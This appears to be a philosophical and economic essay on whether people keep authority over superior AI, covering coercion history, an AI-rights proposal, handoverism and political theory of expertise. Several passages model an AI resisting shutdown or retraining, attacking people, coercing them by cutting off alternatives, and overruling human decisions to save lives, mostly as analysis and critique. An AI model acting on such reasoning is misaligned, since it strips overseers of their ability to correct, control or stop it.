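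Scarce labour therefore encourages coercion by making what each worker produces more valuable, but discourages it by improving workers' alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that coercion increases when scarcity raises the price of what workers produce by more than it raises the value of their alternatives. They use this to explain why falling populations had different results in different parts of Europe. In the west, serfs had better opportunities elsewhere, especially in towns, and serfdom declined. In the east, the price of grain probably rose by more than the value of workers' alternatives, and landlords imposed a "second serfdom".

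The same thing can happen in the example with 1,000 and 10. Suppose the AI side fences off land that people could have farmed, so that people would produce only 4 on their own. Trade still brings the total to 1,012, which is now 8 more than the two sides would produce separately. Splitting that gain equally gives the AI 1,004 and people 8. People do the same work as before, but the AI gains 3 at their expense because it has made them less able to manage alone. It has a reason to do this whenever building the fence uses up less than 3 units of its output.

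After emancipation in the British West Indies in 1838, sugar planters behaved much like this. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, Dippel, Greif and Trefler studied 14 islands up to 1913. Planters lobbied colonial governments to evict and jail smallholders who farmed land without title, since anyone who could live off a small plot had less need to cut cane. Where planters lost power, fewer people went to prison and farm wages rose.

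### Prosecuting workers in a boom

Free workers can face coercion too. Until 1875, a British worker who left a job before the contract ended committed a crime, and employers brought about 10,000 prosecutions a year under Master and Servant law. In *Coercive contract enforcement*, Naidu and Yuchtman (2013) studied what happened when demand for labour rose. They compared districts that specialised in textiles, iron or coal with other districts as the prices of those goods changed. Local magistrates had little effect on the price of iron, so when it rose, they could see the effect of employers suddenly needing more workers.

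Prosecutions went up in all three industries. In a boom, a miner could earn more by moving to another pit, and his employer had more reason to stop him. When Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose faster in counties that had seen more prosecutions. The workers' usefulness did eventually improve their pay, but employers had used the courts to delay it. Parliament changed the law eight years after giving many urban working men the vote, which suggests that workers needed some political power before they could benefit fully from their economic value.

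A later re-examination makes the evidence on prosecutions look weaker. *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"* (Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the original tables and tried other reasonable methods. The results held up in half of the checks, and the test statistics were on average 74% as large as in the original. The results were sensitive to comparing Master and Servant cases with other prosecutions, and to allowing for changes that affected a whole region in a given year. Some of the apparent effect may therefore come from booms that increased prosecutions of every kind.

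In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers have more reason to coerce workers who become better at their present job, while skills that are useful elsewhere protect workers. If AI were the stronger party and could use force, people would be safer if they could feed themselves without it than if they became more useful to it. Specialising for trade usually makes people more useful to their trading partner and less able to support themselves. For example, a population that had given up farming to maintain servers might not be able to return to farming quickly enough to feed itself.

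### Trading to keep the peace

Even if usefulness doesn't put people in charge, it might keep them safe, as the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can.

They start with an AI whose goals people don't share. Its owner has reason to switch it off or retrain it, and it has reason to resist. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. A treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side had destroyed the other.

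Small contracts are easier to enforce. A company might give an AI some computing power to use as it likes, in return for a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have got by attacking. Each side then has a reason to keep the other alive.

An AI that values later gains sufficiently less than present ones does better to attack, however long trading could last. Salib and Goldstein leave out this discounting, and are too optimistic in saying that including it would generally just mean more exchanges before peace became the better choice. If each exchange is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, even an endless series is worth only *3 / (1 − δ)*, which is more than 5,000 only when *δ* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, an AI that valued next year at less than about 80% of this year would do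 better to attack. Even a patient AI should attack if it expects people to attack first. Salib and Goldstein accept this point, and hope that granting the rights would signal people's peaceful intentions.

There is some evidence that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved a party far better than the other at everything.

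In their model, long-term peace depends on human labour staying valuable to AI, and they rely on comparative advantage to keep it valuable. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but that would take computing power away from finding primes, so it hires people and pays them in vaccine formulas. Like Smith, they make an exception for resources that people also need. An AI short of energy would do best to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They also accept that a sufficiently powerful AI could win a war while losing almost nothing, and would have no reason to trade.

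*AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage*, a forum post that builds on their article, turns the prime-number example into a design. Developers would give an AI a goal it could never complete, and make sure that doing its own chores would take more of its resources than supplying what people wanted in return. It would then have a reason to find out what people wanted and supply it. One commenter replied with a story about two people on an island with just enough food for both, who do well to cooperate. But if one of them is an alien who can split into two copies, then once it becomes the better worker, it gains by killing the other and giving the food to its copy. The post's reply was that the alien might get hurt in the fight, which is a reason to fear people whether or not they are useful. Another commenter raised the problem of Smith's horses, that people's work might be worth less to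 the AI than their keep.

Salib and Goldstein have a second argument for peace that also doesn't depend on usefulness. If a war between people and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gave them more than that. The terms would change with the balance of power. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% from a war and people could expect 4%. A settlement that left people with 5%, and no influence over the rest, would still be better for both than fighting.

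If the proposal worked, it would secure people's lives, their property and an income from trade, but it would not give them authority over AI. Salib and Goldstein compare the relationship to that between large predators and the small fish that feed safely on debris in their mouths. The fish get a meal, but they don't decide where the predators swim. In the prime-number example, too, people can refuse to repair the servers, but they have no say in whether the AI should look for primes.

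The proposal would also take away some of people's authority over AI. A company can currently delete or retrain its AI systems whenever it likes. If an AI could sue over its own destruction, the company might owe damages for switching it off against its will. Salib and Goldstein accept such limits because they think a threat of deletion would make any contract with an AI closer to extortion than to a bargain.

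Salib and Goldstein don't want people to give up all control. They would deny AI systems any right to privacy, to improve themselves or to reproduce without oversight, and would recognise the systems' contracts and property only as long as the systems didn't use their wealth to become more dangerous. Trade would make these rules easier to enforce, because an AI with property has something to lose. But people could make these rules only because they already controlled the legislature and the courts. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and non-citizens can make enforceable contracts in the United States without being able to vote in federal elections. They mention this to show that AI systems might trade securely without political rights, but people could end up trading on the same terms in an economy that AI controlled.

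## Do people hold authority because they judge well, or on other grounds?

The right to vote evidently doesn't depend on usefulness, since a foreign company can't vote in an American election however much it sells there, and a citizen can vote without producing anything. It might depend on good judgment, but then an AI with better judgment would have a better claim to decide. People might also hold authority because they are responsible for what happens, or because they are entitled to run their own affairs, even badly.

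### Ruling as a trade

The idea that whoever governs best should govern is much older than economics. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates imagines a city founded with a farmer, a builder, a weaver and a shoemaker. He argues that because people have different aptitudes, the city gets more and better goods if each of the four sticks to one trade and supplies the others than if each divides his time between making his own food, house, clothes and shoes. He then applies this rule to soldiers and finally to rulers. He argues that a carpenter and a shoemaker would do little harm by swapping trades, but that a craftsman who took up ruling could ruin the city.

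This resembles Ricardo's reasoning, but Plato assigns ruling by absolute advantage. He thinks philosophy is a better life than politics, so his philosophers would rather not rule, and the city has to make them take their turn. They probably give up more by ruling than anyone else in the city would, but Plato has them rule because he thinks nobody else can do it properly.

Plato also compares a city to a ship whose owner is strong but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors fight over the helm and dismiss the one man who can navigate as a stargazer. This is a good argument for letting the navigator steer, but a weaker one for letting him choose the destination, because knowing how to navigate doesn't tell him where the owner wants to go.

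Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a leading theorist of the French Revolution, made a milder version of the argument in 1789. He thought most citizens of a modern commercial country lacked the education and leisure to make laws, so they should appoint representatives. He regarded this as the division of labour applied to politics. In a 1795 speech he added that people become freer by having others do as much as possible on their behalf, but less free if they give all these jobs to the same few people.

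In Sieyès's account, citizens delegate lawmaking but keep the right to choose the lawmakers. But he limited that right. In another text of 1789, he compared those who contributed to the public costs to the real shareholders of a great enterprise. Women, children, foreigners and people who contributed nothing would have society's protection but no say in how it was run. By that standard, people who no longer worked or paid taxes because AI had replaced them would lose their vote.

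### The diner and the cook

In Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle defends letting ordinary citizens elect officials and review their conduct, though not hold the highest offices themselves. He considers the objection that only experts should do this, just as only a doctor can tell whether another doctor has treated a patient well. He answers that in some crafts the maker is not the only judge or the best one. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a helmsman judges a rudder better than the carpenter who made it, and a diner judges a feast better than the cook.

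This reply is useful to anyone defending human control of AI, because a diner can judge a meal without being able to cook. But it is still an argument from competence. The diner has authority over the meal because he is the one who can taste it. There is much he can't taste, such as salmonella, and he can't judge the meal until it is cooked. An AI's climate plan might take 50 years to go wrong, and by then it would be too late for the people living with it to reject it.

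Aristotle's second argument was that a crowd can judge better than any of its members, much as a dinner to which many people bring dishes can be better than one provided by a single host. He didn't think this was true of every crowd. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has similarly argued that diverse groups can out-think individual experts. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that nobody has worked out whether groups would keep this advantage over a mind whose abilities are unlike those of any human group.

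### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them the right to govern. He argues that someone who gives correct advice still needs a further justification for being the boss, and he calls overlooking this the expert/boss fallacy.

A Wisconsin court made a similar distinction in 2016, when it allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but not to let its score determine a sentence. This was an easy case for Estlund's side, because COMPAS had no great expertise. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* cites research finding that the program did no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information.

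Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it does better than chance, and that rule by experts lacks authority because reasonable people could object to any proposed group of experts. So even on his theory, people who controlled AI no better than chance would have trouble defending their authority over it.

Estlund also allows that a person can come under someone's authority without agreeing to it. In one of his examples, a flight attendant at the scene of a plane crash orders an uninjured passenger to help with the wounded. The passenger would be wrong to refuse, so in Estlund's view refusing doesn't free him from the duty to obey. If an AI were directing the rescue and knew far better than anyone else how to save the wounded, it is hard to see why refusing would free him from that duty either.

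The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave expertise a larger role. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally justified when people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by using their own judgment. He added that they should let the instructions replace their own weighing of those reasons, because otherwise they would lose the benefit.

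Suppose someone faces a long series of choices between two options. An AI picks the better option 95% of the time and she picks it 80% of the time, with independent errors. They will disagree on 23 choices in 100, and the AI will be right in 19 of those. She gets 95 in 100 right if she always follows the AI, but only 87.5 if she follows her own judgment in a random half of the disagreements.

Raz's theory could therefore give a superior AI authority over people who never agreed to it. But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a spouse is plausibly one of these. Governing a country is much less clearly one, and anyone who uses the exception to defend human control has to show that it also covers decisions that affect other people.

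People also need a way to tell whether the authority serves them well. They can judge a central bank by watching inflation. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that a superintelligent AI would be much harder to judge, because its actions could change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened otherwise. The AI could also foresee how people would measure its performance, and influence the measures.

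### When only results count

The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that a vote is a small share of power over other people, and that nobody has a basic right to such power. In his view, people should have it only if the arrangement as a whole does most to protect people's fundamental rights and interests. This is awkward for anyone who sees human control of AI as a kind of personal freedom, because an official who vetoes an AI's plan for a new vaccine is also deciding for everyone who would have taken it.

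In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that citizens shouldn't have to accept important decisions from an ignorant electorate, just as a defendant shouldn't have to accept a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence. He agrees with Estlund that knowledge doesn't give anyone authority, but argues that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling others, a claim that is easier to defend. Applied to AI, this claim might disqualify the human overseers without giving the AI their authority, though somebody would still have to decide.

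For now, a person who cares only about results has good reason to keep people in charge, since nobody can verify that a very capable AI would keep doing what people want. That reason would disappear if someone could reliably verify this. Even then, people would need to know what counted as a good result and whether they were getting one. If only the AI could judge that, people would have to trust its own claim that it should hold authority.

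### Useful without authority, and the reverse

Many people are useful without being in charge. An engineer may be the only person who understands her firm's main product and still have no vote on whether the firm sells it. Slavery is the starkest example. Aristotle mentions masters who left the running of their households to an overseer to devote themselves to politics or philosophy. The arrangement resembles that of the lawyer and her secretary, except that the overseer might himself be a slave. Roman masters had slaves run farms, shops and ships, but the slaves' skill gave them no right to any of it.

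People without formal authority can still have some power in practice. A Roman slave who ran a shop made most of its daily decisions, and some of these slaves saved enough to buy their freedom. An engineer whom nobody can replace can threaten to leave, which may give her leverage. But the Roman master could sell even his best manager at any time, and the engineer's employer can still cancel the product.

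Medicine provides the best example of authority without expertise. In an English case from 1993, a man with schizophrenia, whom the court called C, developed gangrene in his foot. His surgeon put his chance of surviving without an amputation at 15%. C refused the operation, and he also had the delusion that he had enjoyed an international career in medicine. The court ruled that nobody could amputate without his consent. (He recovered with other treatment, though the ruling didn't depend on it.)

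C's right resembles the veto that people want over AI, but it depended on competence. The court first asked whether C could understand, believe and weigh what the doctors had told him. If he couldn't, others would have decided for him. So a patient needs much less knowledge than a surgeon, but still needs some. If people lost the ability to understand even a simple account of what an AI proposed, they would fail the test that C passed.

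C's decision also concerned his own leg. A patient with a dangerous infectious disease can refuse medicine, but in many countries the authorities can isolate her to protect others. Human control of AI usually affects other people more than C's decision did.

Voters decide for others as well as themselves, and most democracies let adults vote without testing what they know. The United States once allowed literacy tests, which officials in the South used to keep Black citizens from voting, and that history gives strong reason to distrust anyone who offers to measure political competence. But voting is an imperfect example of authority without expertise, because voters mostly choose who will decide policy rather than deciding it themselves. Countries also don't let young children vote, presumably because they doubt children's judgment. And a follower of Aristotle would say that voters are competent,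 at least to judge how a government has treated them.

Trusts seem even more promising for people who expect to know less than AI, but a trust can protect beneficiaries without giving them authority over the trustee. A trustee manages money for a beneficiary, must act in the beneficiary's interests and answers to a court if she doesn't. A child therefore has a claim on the trustee but can't direct her. Even adult beneficiaries usually can't tell a trustee which shares to buy, though in English law they can end the trust and take the property if they are all adults of sound mind, are together entitled to the whole of it and agree to do so.

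Some political theorists hold that a government's authority resembles a trustee's. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* considers this the theory most favorable to rule by AI, because a trustee can be the right choice without the beneficiary's permission. But the arrangement has to remain revocable, and somebody has to be able to tell whether the trustee is doing well. When the beneficiary is a child, a court can judge this. People under a superintelligent trustee might have no court able to understand its work, and unlike a child, they would never grow up and take control themselves.

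### Could a superior AI govern legitimately?

The same paper considers a hypothetical AI with binding authority over one limited area, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human governments would keep all their other powers, could suspend or end the AI's role, and would have to renew its mandate periodically. The paper assumes, in the AI's favor, that it at least tries to do its job, then applies six tests, including whether people could hold the AI to account and whether the system would survive a failure.

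The arrangement fails at least four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures. One is that the whole system would depend on a single AI. The other is that the AI's mandate would tend to grow, because legislatures that saw it perform well would vote to give it more to do. Even if each vote were democratic, the legislatures would end up with little left to decide.

The remaining two failures are more fundamental. People couldn't follow the AI's reasons for its decisions, and they couldn't effectively contest those decisions. Better tools might eventually reveal how the AI reasoned, but that wouldn't help if the reasoning were beyond human understanding. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being at the mercy of someone who could interfere with you at will. By that definition, people would be unfree under an AI whose decisions they couldn't effectively contest, even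 if it never harmed them.

These two objections are based on entitlement, because they would apply even if the AI governed superbly. But meeting them depends partly on people's competence. A central bank can be secretive, but it still has to face questions from legislators, and they can replace its governor. If one check, such as openness, is weak, the others still work. With a superintelligent AI, they would all weaken together, because each depends on people being able to judge what the AI has done.

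A critic could object that an undemocratic ruler was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. The paper replies that existing institutions get mixed results on these tests, with central banks doing fairly well. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions. The reply won't persuade Arneson, who would ask why being able to follow a ruler's reasons should matter if the ruler protected everyone's rights better.

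### Handing over on purpose

Some people want AI to take charge, a view its critics call handoverism. According to Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, supporters expect humanity to survive but to entrust its future to AI, and many of them regard this as one of the better outcomes. Teslo, who had recently moved to San Francisco, reports hearing the idea from people who build AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, estimates that 30–40% of people who work on AI safety support it, though this figure doesn't come from a survey. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has denied holding the view. Williams doubts the denial, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

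Teslo's objection is mainly about who is entitled to authority. She argues that people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed, and asks what democracy would mean there and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) recounts a related argument by the bioethicist Nick Agar, that a power people can't understand still rules them even if it means well.

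Teslo would find it harder to reject a handover made by consent. If people are entitled to decide their future, perhaps they could give that right to an AI by referendum. John Stuart Mill thought a person couldn't sell himself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that was the reason for respecting his choices. A permanent handover raises the same difficulty, and it would also bind people not yet born, who couldn't have voted.

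The case for handing authority to an AI depends on a final human judgment. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction if people had first determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. This is an argument from the AI's competence, and she reasonably asks how anyone could determine that it was aligned. People who expect to be too ignorant to govern would have to get this one decision right, and they couldn't correct a mistake later, as Aristotle's diner can by eating somewhere else.

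Mowshowitz dislikes handover too, but argues that its opponents have no better plan other than not building superintelligent AI. He thinks the alternatives he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, an entitlement to stay in charge has little practical value unless people use it before such an AI exists.

### Altman, the Pope and Burnham

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took a position close to this in November 2026. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) reports that he wrote that people shouldn't cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement should ultimately limit AI progress. He also opposed a future in which people do only the tasks that AI systems see fit to reward. That future is close to what people would have if comparative advantage secured their jobs but not their authority.

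Altman's statement relies on people's right to decide. He didn't claim that people would choose better than a superintelligence, and "always" suggests he wouldn't change his mind if they chose worse. O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, calls the position incoherent because AI already shapes what gets rewarded. He argues that programmers who won't use AI will lose out to colleagues who do. But employers and customers set those rewards, and they could set different ones. O'Shei's argument is better evidence that people can keep a right to decide while feeling they have little choice about how to use that right.

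Pope Leo XIV relied more on responsibility when he addressed AI scientists in October 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, quotes him as saying that people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" the uses of AI, since its future depends on human choices. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he also warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, and wanted decisions about human life and freedom to stay under human oversight. His position is close to what Susskind calls a moral limit on automation.

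Authority based on responsibility is harder to give up than authority based on entitlement, because people can usually waive a right but can't escape a duty just by handing the work to someone else. A parent who lets a surgeon operate on her child is still answerable for choosing the surgeon, but she would be irresponsible if she insisted on operating herself. If an AI were clearly the better surgeon, responsible people would let it operate and would try to keep the ability to stop it or choose another. The Pope's argument therefore supports a human duty to supervise AI more than it supports requiring humans to make every decision themselves.

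On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, appealed to both democratic entitlement and danger. In the statement that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. He was prompted to speak by the danger. In a transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he reads from a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute said it believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

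Burnham concluded that people must "always" keep control. The danger from AI supports keeping control until someone can show that AI is safe, but only the democratic claim could support keeping it forever. His first principle also requires people to be competent enough to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

### If human control cost lives

An entitlement is easy to defend when honoring it does little harm. Suppose a country of 60 million people could save 10,000 more lives a year by letting an AI run its health service. Keeping the service under human authority would then mean 10,000 more deaths a year.

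People could keep the final say without losing that many lives if they usually took the AI's advice, as a sensible patient does with a good doctor. If they rejected 5% of its advice, and that advice was no more important than the rest, they would lose 500 lives a year instead of 10,000. On numbers alone, that could be worthwhile. A working human veto would save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the yearly chance of an AI killing the whole population by more than 1 in 120,000.

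This defence is based on the number of lives saved, so it appeals to results, not entitlement. It also assumes the veto would work. If the AI proved completely trustworthy, the veto would prevent no disasters and the 500 deaths would still occur. The death toll could also be much larger, since people might reject the advice that mattered most, as some do with vaccines.

Many people would still think that those deaths didn't give the AI a right to take over. If a rich country could save 500 lives a year by annexing a poorer neighbour and running its hospitals, few people would think that justified the annexation. The rich country ought to offer its doctors. The neighbour might be foolish to refuse them, but the decision would belong to the neighbour, because people can have a right to make a choice that is wrong.

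The comparison is weaker when the people who die aren't the ones who chose. An adult Jehovah's Witness can refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, but if she refuses one for her young child, courts in many countries will order it anyway. Human control over AI is more like the second case, because voters who rejected the AI's advice would be risking the lives of children and of everyone who had voted the other way. People's entitlement to decide therefore can't justify human control however many deaths it causes. Democracies already tolerate many deaths from bad health policy without anyone concluding that they have lost the right to govern themselves, so the limit can be high, but it is undefined in all of these theories.

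A court that orders a transfusion for a child over her parents' objections usually leaves her in their custody and doesn't interfere with their other decisions. An AI could in principle have the same limited role, overruling people only to prevent an enormous number of deaths. But someone would have to decide when the number was large enough. If the AI decided, it would hold the final authority, and people would make only the decisions it left to them. People would sometimes get it wrong if they decided instead, and some of them would die as a result.
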